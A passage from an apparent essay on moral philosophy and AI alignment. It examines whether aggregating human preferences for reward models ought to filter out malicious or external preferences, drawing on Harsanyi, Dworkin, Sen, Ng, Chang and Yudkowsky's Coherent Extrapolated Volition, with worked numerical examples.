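These considerations help much less when a large majority is mildly hostile to a small, distinct minority. Members of the majority need not fear being next, because they can see they aren't in the target group. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has a minority of 50 and considers barring them from the public swimming pool. Each member of the minority would lose 10 units, fear included, and each of the other 950 people would gain 0.6 units from not having to share the water. The losses total 500 and the gains 570, so a rule that adds up all gains and losses would bar the minority.

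If m is the minority's share of the population, L the loss to each of its members and g the gain to everyone else, the exclusion raises the total whenever

g > L × m / (1 − m)

With L at 10, the gain that each member of the majority needs is surprisingly small:

| Minority's share of the population | Gain per majority member at which exclusion breaks even |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.29 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
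| 5% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.10 |

The smaller a minority is, the less each member of the majority has to dislike it for their combined preferences to outweigh the minority's. Small preferences also add up across a large audience. If ten million people watch a video of one person's humiliation and gain 0.001 units each, their enjoyment outweighs any loss to that person smaller than 10,000 units.

A defender of unfiltered aggregation could dispute the figures, since nobody has a reliable way to measure such gains and losses. Exclusion may harm each victim hundreds of times as much as it benefits anyone else, and a majority that gains only a slight feeling of superiority might lose nothing if that feeling went away. Sharing a pool might also reduce the hostility. These replies are sensible, but they make the minority's protection depend on how the measurements turn out.

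Smart could add that such a town is unlikely to exist. Ng can't, because he holds that ultimate moral principles apply in every conceivable circumstance and that nobody may dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical. He uses this standard against rights, including a right to make contracts, with a story in which the Devil offers everyone on earth ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. By the same standard, the swimming pool case counts against welfarism even if it is far-fetched. Ng would probably accept that the exclusion is right if the total is higher. He takes a similar view of the Mars case, saying that he would see nothing absurd in paying compensation if it raised welfare, all things considered.

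People who can't accept this have a reason to want a filter or a constraint. Giving hostile gains less weight would only raise the amount of hostility needed. The defenders fairly point out that a filter can also remove decent preferences by mistake.

Pooled labels lack the protection for the minority that Ng and Smart have in mind. The welfare sum includes the debtor's loss of 10, but comparisons don't record how much anyone loses. An asylum seeker insulted by answer A also has no influence on the reward model unless she is an annotator.

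### The Pareto objection to filters

Filters can conflict with the Pareto principle, the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome must rank higher.

A contractor offers to cut down the hedges of two feuding neighbours. Each would lose 1 unit from losing his own hedge but gain 3 from enjoying the other's loss. Each would therefore come out 2 units ahead, so both want the hedges cut, and nobody else is affected. The unfiltered sum is +4. Filtering out the malicious enjoyment makes it −2, so the filtered rule keeps the hedges against the wishes of both neighbours.

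The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the objection a general form in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). Suppose a method sometimes ranks one outcome above another even though everyone is equally well off in both. If the lower-ranked outcome also gave everyone a tiny extra benefit, everyone would prefer it. But the method would still rank it lower, provided the benefit was small enough and the method didn't react abruptly to tiny changes. In the neighbours' case, cutting the hedges is worth 2 units to each of them, and so is a new garden bench for each. The filtered rule gives the hedge-cutting −2 and the benches +4. If the contractor adds a gift worth 0.1 units to each neighbour, both will prefer the hedge-cutting by 2.1 to 2, but the filtered rule will still rank it lower, at −1.8 against +4.

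Harsanyi's theorem makes the conflict hard to avoid. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain its central step with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two ways of tossing a coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

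Under either coin toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. If we count a pair of coconuts as zero, the value of giving Ann and Bob their fruit together must equal the value of giving Ann her apple alone plus the value of giving Bob his strawberry alone, which is why the values are added. A filtered sum can satisfy the other axioms of expected utility, so it must violate the Pareto principle unless it is equivalent to another weighted sum of the original utilities.

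The most direct reply is that unanimity has no authority when it rests on malice. We normally defer to unanimous preferences because they suggest that a change is good for everyone, or at least that nobody has grounds for complaint. Here each neighbour does have grounds for complaint, because he loses his hedge, and he accepts the loss only because the other will suffer too. This reply doesn't require anyone to stop them. They may be free to cut down their own hedges, but a third party can still decline to treat their ill will as a reason to help.

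Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in applying the Pareto principle to what is better for each person, whereas Harsanyi applied it to what each person prefers. Their version helps the reply, because someone who thinks that malicious enjoyment does a person no good can say that the hedge-cutting is worse for both neighbours, however much they want it, and that rejecting it agrees with the principle. But Smart and Ng think that pleasure is good for people whatever its source. If they are right, the hedge-cutting leaves both neighbours better off, and the filter denies each of them 2 units of welfare without benefiting anyone. Whether the Pareto objection succeeds therefore depends on the disagreement about the deluded sadist.

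Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also list published objections to the principle. Some philosophers and economists reject it for risky prospects but keep it for outcomes that are certain. Rejecting it only under risk doesn't resolve the case of the hedges, which involves no uncertainty.

In a comment published in 2003, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that Kaplow and Shavell's proof holds people's utility functions fixed. The proof shows that, for one given set of preferences, a method that respects the Pareto principle can rank outcomes by people's utilities, but not that the method must combine those utilities in the same way when preferences are different. This leaves room for information other than utility. For instance, a rule could add up people's utilities, giving everyone a positive weight but a smaller one to people with many malicious preferences. If everyone preferred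 an outcome, its weighted sum would be higher, so the rule would respect the Pareto principle. Yet it would not be welfarist in the usual sense, because the weights would depend on what people's preferences are about.

This answers the claim that only welfarists can respect the Pareto principle, but it doesn't justify the filter that saved the hedges. With any positive weights, the neighbours' gains of 2 units each still add up to a positive number. The rule would also give less weight to a malicious person's ordinary preferences, such as a wish for better medical care.

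A result in research on moral uncertainty suggests that the Pareto principle can fail for reasons other than malice. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) combine the verdicts of several ethical theories, weighting each theory according to how many people support it. They then adjust the weights for each action, because a theory can be less reliable in some circumstances. For example, a theory that depends on predicting consequences deserves less trust when there is little time to calculate.

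Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save a stock of scarce insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand room. One theory, act utilitarianism, judges each action by its consequences. The other, two-level utilitarianism, follows a rule if one applies and calculates consequences otherwise. Both theories score the left room higher:

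| | Score for left room | Weight for left room | Score for right room | Weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The original weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The robot has little computing power, so every score that depends on predicting consequences gets a tenth of its weight. Both scores for the left room depend on prediction, so their weights shrink equally and return to 0.6 and 0.4 when rescaled to add up to 1. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism can rely on a simple rule about saving lives, so its score keeps its full weight and counts for much more than the other theory's. The robot goes right, although both theories favour going left.

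Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of methods, and they compare it to Simpson's paradox. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the Pareto principle is not necessarily a fault in a method that takes context into account.

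The unanimity is among ethical theories, not people, and no malice is involved, so the result supports filters only by analogy. With the original weights, the right room would have scored 1.2. It scores 2.61 because the adjustment reduces the influence of the theory under which it scored zero, and a critic could call that a defect in the adjustment instead of a reason to give up the Pareto principle. The reversal also requires different weights for the two rooms. If the weights were the same, the room that ranked higher under both theories would always win. Developers who trust some annotators more than others can avoid this particular problem by giving each annotator the same weight for both responses in a comparison.

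## Filters based on whom a preference is about

The commuters want a new road for themselves, while the onlookers want another person, the debtor, to be shamed. This difference can be described without moral terms, so a filter based only on it would not require anyone to judge whether a preference is cruel. Such a filter seems to offer a way to deny the fourth premise of the circularity argument, that excluding immoral preferences requires a standard of right and wrong.

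### Personal and external preferences

The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) examines it at length. Dworkin calls a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about which goods or opportunities other people get. His example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black candidates. The applicant's preference for the exclusion is personal to the extent that he favours it for improving his own chances, and external to the extent that he favours it out of contempt for Black people.

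External preferences don't have to be hostile. A wish for strangers to have clean water is external, and so is a wish to ban a book on moral grounds. Dworkin thought the only defensible utilitarianism would ignore all external preferences.

Chang points out that Dworkin never says what a "good" is. If enjoying a neighbour's humiliation is one of Ben's goods, his preference for it counts as personal, and the filter lets it through. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have something narrower in mind, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

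### The double-counting argument

Dworkin's argument for the filter starts from the claim that utilitarianism is appealing because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, he argues, people's chances of getting what they want depend partly on how much others respect or like them, which he calls a form of double counting.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose each of two people has a utility made up of a self-regarding part, s, plus a coefficient, b, times the other person's self-regarding part:

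U₁ = s₁ + b₁ × s₂

U₂ = s₂ + b₂ × s₁

A positive b means that a person wants the other to do well, a negative b means ill will, and zero means indifference. Adding the two utilities gives

U₁ + U₂ = (1 + b₂) × s₁ + (1 + b₁) × s₂

Each person's own interests therefore get a weight of 1 plus the other person's b. In a larger group, the weight is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's b towards that person. If 30 neighbours each have a b of −0.04 towards a man, his weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the total goes up when he is hurt. Setting every b to zero gives everyone a weight of 1.

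Affection distorts the weights too. Suppose Sarah and Tom both want the last place on a pottery course, which would be worth 5 units to either of them. Sarah has four friends, each with a b of 0.25 towards her, and Tom has just moved to town and knows nobody. Giving Sarah the place adds 5 + 4 × 0.25 × 5 = 10 units to the total, while giving it to Tom adds 5.

Chang reports that H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, suggested in reply that leaving out external preferences is a form of undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Sarah's friends want her to get the place. Dworkin would say that the total of 10 counts Sarah's wish twice, while Hart could say that it counts five people's wishes once each. Both descriptions give the same total, so the arithmetic can't settle which is right. Chang concludes that the charge of double counting begs the question, because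 it persuades only someone who has already decided that the friends' wishes should not count.

*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), an article on Dworkin's final version of the argument, also describes a Sarah whose preference gets double value. It attributes the fault to the utilitarian's moral inconsistency, regardless of the arithmetic. This is a better reading of Dworkin, who later explained that he had used the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. But a filter that depends on a charge of moral inconsistency is no longer free of moral premises.

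Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Under utilitarianism, everyone's preferences have equal weight. The Nazi's theory contradicts this, so Dworkin thinks a utilitarian cannot consistently stay neutral between the two theories.

Chang doubts that this is a contradiction. Utilitarians can believe that a theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count the satisfaction its followers get, as they would with any other taste. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds that if the Nazi's preference won the count, the justification for following it would be utilitarian, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim to be right. Chang still finds the position awkward. Utilitarians who took it would behave like pollsters, sacrificing some people's interests to views that they themselves consider baseless,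 because those views are popular.

Even if the argument justifies excluding the Nazi's preferences, it doesn't support Dworkin's whole filter. The argument also excludes the preferences of people who follow Rawls's theory of justice, since that is a rival to utilitarianism. And it gives no reason to exclude the preferences of someone who simply feels more sympathy for people like himself, because a feeling isn't a rival theory.

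### Sen's liberal paradox

Another case for the filter starts from individual liberty. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting people's private choices can conflict with respecting their unanimous preferences. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which either a prude, a lewd man, or nobody reads.

The prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he relishes the thought of the prude's discomfort. His next choice is to read it himself, and he likes it least if nobody does. The paradox then takes three steps:

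1. Whether the lewd man reads is his own business, and he would rather read than leave the book unread. So "the lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Whether the prude reads is the prude's own business, and he would rather not. So "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

The ranking runs in a circle, and every outcome is worse than some other.

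To see from the formula what causes the trouble, suppose reading the book is worth 1 to the lewd man and −1 to the prude, and each has a b of −2 towards the other.

| Outcome | Prude's own part | Lewd man's own part | Prude's utility | Lewd man's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewd man reads | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Prude reads | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

These utilities produce the rankings in Sen's story only because both coefficients are below −1, which means each man cares more about thwarting the other than about what he reads himself. If both coefficients were zero, the lewd man would read the book and there would be no circle.

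In 1975, Julian Blau defined meddling using only the order in which people rank outcomes. Someone meddles if they oppose another person's private choice more strongly than they care about their own. The prude ranks "nobody reads" first, reading the book himself second, and "the lewd man reads" last. The gap between first and last, which concerns the lewd man's choice, contains the gap between first and second, which concerns the prude's own, so the prude is meddling. Blau and others considered disregarding meddlesome preferences as a way out of the paradox.

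Craven (1982) describes how this could work. A liberal prude would not want society to count his preference for "nobody reads" over "the lewd man reads". But he can't withdraw only that preference. He also prefers "nobody reads" to reading the book himself, and he prefers reading it himself to letting the lewd man read it. Together these imply the preference he withdrew, so he must withdraw the second one too. The two men are then no longer unanimous, and the Pareto principle no longer applies. Craven adds that a third person could break the unanimity in the same way, by declining to support an outcome that goes against the other two people's rights.

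Craven's prude withdraws his own preference, which is different from a developer deleting it for him. Allan Gibbard's solution explains why people might object to the deletion. Gibbard let people waive their rights, so the two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man does not. Sen replied that this always sacrifices personal rights to preferences about other people's lives, and that a committed liberal might refuse to sign. Chang sides with Gibbard. He thinks it is illiberal to protect the men from their own priorities if both really do care more about each other's reading than about their own, and that if one of them refuses to sign, they were never unanimous, all things considered.

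The conflict doesn't always arise. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives conditions under which a test that combines people's preferences with their objective interests ranks policies the same way as the Pareto principle. Chang notes that the conflict disappears if the Pareto principle applies only to personal preferences, since both men would then favour letting the lewd man read. He rejects this restriction because he thinks a principle about what people unanimously want should cover everything they want.

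Disregarding meddlesome preferences therefore gives an attractive result in Sen's example, but someone has to decide what counts as meddling. Most people would agree that reading a novel is a private matter, but they disagree about whether hitting a child, carrying a gun or refusing to hire someone is. A parent who objects when a neighbour beats his own children is meddling only if the beating is the neighbour's own business, and the structure of the parent's preference doesn't settle whether it is.

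### Removing malice and keeping kindness

Setting every b to zero removes both the torturer's and the nurse's preferences. Ng's rule keeps the happiness that people get from others' welfare and removes only their concern for others beyond that happiness, which he calls non-affective altruism.

The formula's b has a felt part and a bare part. Suppose a child's recovery is worth 10 units to the child. The mother's happiness adds 4 units (the felt part), and she also wants the recovery for its own sake with a strength of 5 (the bare part), so her b is (4 + 5) / 10 = 0.9. Ben's b towards his neighbour is −0.5, of which −0.2 is enjoyment and −0.3 is bare ill will.

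| | Count everything | Ng (drop bare concern) | Dworkin (drop all of b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child recovers | 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 |
| Neighbour loses 10 units | −10 + 2 + 3 = −5 | −10 + 2 = −8 | −10 |

Neither filter changes the verdict in these two cases, but they treat the debtor's case differently. Dworkin's filter removes the 30 onlookers' amusement. Ng's filter keeps it because it is something they feel, so under that filter the town publishes the debtor's photograph.

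Setting only the negative values to zero would remove the influence of malice and keep that of kindness. The argument from double counting can't justify this compromise, because the affection of Sarah's friends distorts the weights just as hostility does. Treating the two differently needs a further reason, such as that kindness is good and malice is bad, or that we owe people help with their generous projects but not with their cruel ones. Both of these are moral reasons, and Harsanyi gave a reason of this sort for leaving out preferences that arise from ill will.

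The compromise also fails to correct favouritism. Chang describes a white man who takes some pleasure in Black people's success but more in that of other whites. Suppose a town has 900 white and 100 Black residents. Each white resident has a b of 0.002 towards every other white resident and 0.001 towards every Black resident. For simplicity, the Black residents have a b of zero towards everyone else. A white resident's interests then have a weight of 1 + 899 × 0.002, or about 2.8, and a Black resident's have a weight of 1 + 900 × 0.001 = 1.9. The compromise changes nothing because no coefficient is negative, so a benefit to a white resident still counts about 47% more than the same benefit to a Black resident.

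Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, draws the line elsewhere, between moral and nonmoral goals. He asks which norms people would have reason to recommend to one another if they had no moral commitments yet. They must set aside everyone's existing moral principles, not just their own, because otherwise the principles they are trying to justify would return as premises. What remains is what people want for themselves and for others. Baron therefore keeps altruism, and argues that it does most of the work. If A is the weight someone gives to each other person's good, then persuading one listener to do an extra amount of good, G, for the speaker and for each of N other people is worth

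G + A × G × N

With G at 1, A at 0.01 and N at 1,000, the total is 11, and 10 of those units come from altruism.

Baron's approach addresses the charge of circularity directly, but it doesn't clearly remove cruelty. It sets aside a belief in retribution because that is a moral belief. A sadist's delight in suffering involves no such belief, so it looks like an ordinary nonmoral goal. Baron could reply that people would not recommend a norm of helping sadists, since it would serve almost nobody. That may be true where anyone could be the victim, but it is less convincing where a large majority dislikes a small minority. In that case, Baron has to rely on people's altruism extending to the minority. He says his article does not complete the case for equal consideration.

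### Estimating b from choices

A filter that sets b to zero requires an estimate of how much of each choice b explains. The simplest test offers someone the chance to give something up so that another person gains or loses. If Ben will give up at most 5 units to make his neighbour lose 10, then his b is −5/10, or −0.5.

Ordinary choices rarely show whether a preference is about oneself or about others, because most choices affect both. Suppose a whites-only admissions policy reduces Black applicants' welfare by 2 units for each white applicant. If a white applicant values a place at v and gives Black applicants' welfare a weight of b, his preference for the policy has a strength of v − 2b. A strength of 2 could mean that v is 2 and b is 0, so he only wants a place, or that v is 1 and b is −0.5, so he wants a place half as much and also wants Black applicants to fail. More choices of the same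 kind would not distinguish these explanations. Asking about a school he has no intention of attending would help, because an applicant who only wanted a place would be indifferent to its policy, while a hostile one would still favour excluding Black applicants.

Researchers would therefore need choices in which the effect on the chooser varies independently of the effect on others. They would also need to measure what the others gain or lose, in the same units, without relying on the chooser's opinion. To separate Ng's two kinds of concern, they would need some choices with consequences that the chooser will never learn about. One coefficient per chooser is not enough, because people feel differently about different people. A thousand people have 999,000 attitudes towards one another, so in practice researchers would have to estimate attitudes towards groups and decide which groups to include.

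Baron would ask people to judge outcomes directly, because he thinks that goals are the standards people use to judge outcomes and that choices often fail to match those standards. A direct question avoids the problem of entangled stakes. But it depends on people admitting their ill will, and a hostile annotator who knows the purpose of the question has a reason to lie.

Annotators who label training data for reward models usually compare answers to questions that somebody else asked, and they get the same pay whichever answer they choose. They have almost no personal stake in the choice, so nearly all the preferences they express are about what another person should receive. A filter that applied Dworkin's definition literally would delete most of this data, including the judgement that a suicidal user should get a kind answer.

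### What passes and what disappears

Even with perfect estimates, a structural filter detects only hostility, so it lets through ruthlessly selfish demands for an unfair share. Suppose 900 white applicants would each gain 0.5 units if the law school excluded 100 Black applicants, who would each lose 4. The white applicants feel no hostility and only want less competition, so every b is already zero and the filter changes nothing. The gains total 450 units and the losses 400, so the aggregate favors exclusion by 50 units.

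Suppose one of the white applicants thinks the exclusion is unjust and would rather lose her place than benefit from it. Her concern for the Black applicants is external, so the filter removes it. Only her personal interest in facing fewer rivals remains, so she counts in the total as a supporter of the policy she opposes.

The filter also removes preferences that people hold on behalf of those who can't state their own. If designers collect utilities only from people who can answer, the interests of young children, future generations and animals enter the total only through somebody's b. Suppose 100 residents would each gain 0.1 units from cheaper eggs, but each would give up 0.3 units to spare the hens the conditions that make the eggs cheap. The unfiltered total is 10 − 30 = −20, so the town keeps its present farms. With every b at zero, the total is +10. Designers could instead include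 the hens' own welfare in the sum, which would be more direct than relying on the residents' pity, but they would then have to make a moral decision about whose welfare to include.

Dworkin goes further and would also discount personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as wanting less of a good on condition that other people get more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would have a reason to stop environmentalists from recycling, since the satisfaction they get from it depends on their convictions and so would not count. Chang proposes keeping people's moral convictions about how they themselves should live and dropping only their convictions about how others should. The recyclers' satisfaction would then count, and so would the principled applicant's preference not to attend a segregated school, but her view that the school should admit Black students still would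 not.

### Prejudice inside personal preferences

Riley (2008) reports in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that Dworkin thought the personal and external parts of a preference are sometimes "inextricably tied together". For example, people who are prejudiced against Black or gay people may intensely want to avoid them. That preference is about their own lives, but it is so mixed with prejudice that nobody can remove the prejudice and count the rest.

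This matters in the segregated swimming pool example, where each of the 950 majority residents would gain 0.6 units from not having to share the water. They can truthfully describe this as a preference about their own swimming. They may wish the minority well and hope that it gets a better pool across town. Their b is then zero or positive, because b measures attitudes to other people's welfare, not to their company. The filter therefore leaves all 570 units of gain in the total, and the town bars the minority from the pool.

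Chang's amendment does not clearly help. He accepts that people's moral objections to seeing pornography can justify restrictions on its public display, as long as those objections concern the experiences they want for themselves and not how others should live. The swimmers could say that they, too, only want to control their own experience. Most people would answer that excluding a neighbour is different from removing a poster, because it denies her something she has a right to. This is a good answer, but it relies on people's rights rather than on whom the swimmers' preference is about.

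According to Riley, Harsanyi admitted that the personal and external parts of a preference may be inseparable, and proposed to classify some personal choices as impermissible because of their content. This would filter out the swimmers' preferences, but it would give up the structural approach. Dworkin preferred to protect people with rights that override the majority's preferences, because a vote can't separate those preferences into personal and external parts.

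### Whether the filter can do without moral premises

Designers with the right data could set every b to zero without making a moral judgement, so the filtered total is not circular in Frankena's sense. But they still need a reason to choose this filter, just as they do for the rule that drops annotators who contradict themselves.

The most promising nonmoral reason to treat external preferences differently is that people know more about their own lives than about other people's. An annotator can judge whether an answer helped her better than she can judge whether it would help a stranger. This would justify giving external preferences less weight when designers treat them as evidence of what is good for others. But it would reduce the influence of people who mean well and are misinformed, while barely affecting people who knowingly want others to be harmed. A sadist already knows that his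 victim suffers, and his preference isn't a judgment about what is good for the victim.

Designers could also say that they only want to add up self-regarding interests, but this describes the filter without defending it. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that anyone who values personal preferences above external ones has rejected welfarism, because they count the source of a satisfaction as well as its size. Riley likewise doubts that utilitarians can consistently drop external preferences if they regard all satisfactions as the same in kind.

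A principle of equality supports the filter. It holds that each person's own interests should have the same weight, however popular or unpopular that person is. Many people accept this principle, including people who disagree about which preferences are wicked, so it is a much less contentious starting point than a list of forbidden desires. It is still a moral premise, and Hart objects that equality might just as well require counting everything that each person wants. Designers also cannot rely on people's preferences to supply this principle, since a majority may reject it.

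## Filters that correct each person's own preferences

A structural filter treats two hostile preferences alike even if one comes from believing a false rumour and the other from malice in someone who knows the facts. Another way to deny the fourth premise of the circularity argument is to count only idealised preferences, which are what people would prefer after correction for ignorance, error or inconsistency. If people would drop their cruel wishes once they understood the facts and themselves, designers could remove those wishes without judging them wrong. They could also tell anyone who complained that the verdict was, in a sense, that person's own.

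### True beliefs

The simplest correction replaces false beliefs with true ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works best. Medicine A is the best treatment and B would do nothing for him, so his informed preference is for A. The correction changes only Ron's beliefs, not his wishes, and works out what he would then choose.

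Correcting people's own preferences works best when their prejudice rests on a false belief. In the swimming pool example, suppose some of the 950 majority residents object only because of a false rumour that the minority spread a skin disease. The ban fails if just 117 of them, about one in eight of the majority, learn the truth and stop minding. The other 833 then gain 0.6 units each from the ban, or 499.8 in total, which is just under the minority's loss of 500, so the pool stays open to everyone.

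Other hostility is harder to correct. Harsanyi describes someone who had good reason to resent a bad teacher and who, years later, resents a stranger with a similar face or accent, perhaps without realising why. Learning the cause might end his resentment, but it might not, because he never believed that the stranger was his teacher and so has no false belief to give up.

Harsanyi's account of motivation allows immoral preferences to survive the correction of false beliefs. He thinks that our desires depend heavily on what we believe the facts are, but that once the facts are settled, our psychological drives determine what we want. Any remaining differences between people's informed preferences must come from inborn drives, which he thinks vary little, and from upbringing and experience, which can vary a lot. Someone who grew up despising a group may therefore still despise it even if they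 have no false beliefs.

Learning the truth can also make people more hostile, as it might if Ben discovered that his neighbour had been stealing from him for years. Smart's deluded sadist would lose his pleasure if he learned that his victims don't exist, but he would still want people to suffer.

Harsanyi did not expect information to make preferences moral. He judges a person's choices both by that person's own informed preferences and by the interests of other people that morality protects. He uses a separate rule to exclude external preferences from the social total. Gabriel draws a similar conclusion from Hume, who thought someone could be fully informed and good at choosing means to ends, yet pursue any end, including harm to others. An AI that followed informed preferences might therefore still need limits on what it may do.

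The correction also depends on who makes it. Harsanyi points out that nobody has direct access to the facts, so each observer has to define Ron's informed preferences using their own best information. If the designers believed the rumour about the skin disease, they would "correct" the tolerant residents' preferences to support the ban.

### Removing inconsistency

A consistency filter takes all of a person's preferences, changes enough of them to remove the contradictions, and produces a ranking that a system can maximise. It removes a hostile preference only if that preference conflicts with something else the person wants and the filter resolves the conflict against it.

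Consistency alone doesn't determine which of a person's conflicting preferences should change. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent. The entry suggests several ways to help this person, such as offering all three toppings at once or asking what they would want after learning that their preferences are circular, and these could lead to different pizzas.

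Suppose a landlord believes that only a tenant's payment record should matter, but turns away immigrants with perfect records. He could become consistent by accepting the immigrants, or by deciding that payment records matter only for people born in the country. If the filter keeps whichever preference is stronger, the result depends on how much he dislikes immigrants. If it always keeps the general principle, it improves the preferences of a landlord with decent principles and bad habits, but it makes a committed racist's preferences worse by removing the exceptions he has been making for people he knows.

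Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A person may have no settled ranking of loyalty to a friend against fairness to a stranger. A procedure that requires a complete ranking would then attribute to that person a preference they do not have.

### Endorsing one's own desires

People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Philosophers call that wish a second-order desire. Writers on AI use the broader term meta-preference for any preference about which of one's preferences should count, or how much. A filter based on endorsement uses a person's meta-preferences to drop or discount the desires that person disowns.

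Harsanyi applies this test to a drug addict who decides, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug but seldom resists it. If the addict shows that he means it, for instance by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts giving up the drug as his real preference. Harsanyi rejects a rival test by the philosopher Richard Brandt, under which a desire is rational if it survives repeated, vivid reflection on the consequences of satisfying it. The addict's craving might survive any amount of such reflection, and Harsanyi sees no reason why the addict should then have to accept the craving.

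The two tests can also disagree about cruelty. If a man is ashamed of enjoying other people's humiliation, his enjoyment would fail Harsanyi's test but might pass Brandt's. Someone else's cruelty could pass Harsanyi's test and fail Brandt's if he is proud of it but would lose his taste for it after picturing the victims often enough.

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, introduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), proposes a more detailed procedure. The AI does most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, while the designers supply the assumptions and the method for combining those preferences. The AI starts from small comparisons in the person's own thinking, such as wanting to be rich rather than poor. The person's meta-preferences can then change the weights of these comparisons before the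 AI combines them into one utility function. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

The procedure can strengthen a person's spite as well as weaken it, depending on whether they admire it or are ashamed of it. Suppose Ben's wish to see his neighbour humiliated has a strength of 5. If he wishes he were less spiteful, the procedure might multiply that by 0.2, leaving 1. If he thinks that real men never forgive, it might multiply it by 1.5, giving 7.5.

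A filter that keeps only the desires a person endorses therefore works best against cruelty the person feels guilty about, and worst against cruelty he thinks is right, such as that of a persecutor who believes he is doing his duty. It can also remove decent feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and he blames himself for being too weak to turn Jim in. The filter would remove Huck's desire to help, and Jim would be sent back.

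Even a perfect synthesis of each person's preferences would leave conflicts between people. *Combining individual preference utility functions* treats combining different people's utilities as a separate, later step, where external preferences cause trouble. If Ben endorses his spite, synthesizing his preferences leaves it unchanged before that step.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, combines all these corrections. It suggested that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from writing their own moral principles into the system. The AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind, extrapolate how that person's wishes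 would change, and act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

Yudkowsky's main example of a hostile wish is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

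This works because Fred already has the right ideal. If he instead admired ruthless avengers and wished he had the nerve to be one, becoming more like his ideal would strengthen his resolve. Yudkowsky hopes that the last condition, developing together, will bring in the social influences that make people nicer. He adds that the AI might decide some influences are not worth extrapolating. But he says he is unsure whether extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature.

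Requiring agreement offers some protection even if no one's character improves. Under Yudkowsky's rules, opposing a plan takes less agreement than launching one, and strong, clear wishes count for more than weak, confused ones. He suggests that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The people facing exclusion from the swimming pool could therefore block their exclusion without showing that the majority's wish was immoral. But Yudkowsky doubted these rules almost at once, because they might also make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design.

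Arbital describes a scenario in which 90% of people are what it calls "selfish bastards", who would still, after every reasonable correction, endorse a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. The artificial people don't exist yet, so they have no say in the outcome and no veto to protect them. Arbital proposes that the AI use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the process without the parts of anyone's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power.

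Arbital defends this fallback as poetic justice. People who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others treat them the same way. This answers the complaint well, but the fallback is still a moral filter, because it removes people's indifference to others rather than their mistakes, and it applies only when the contributors find the uncensored result too horrible to allow.

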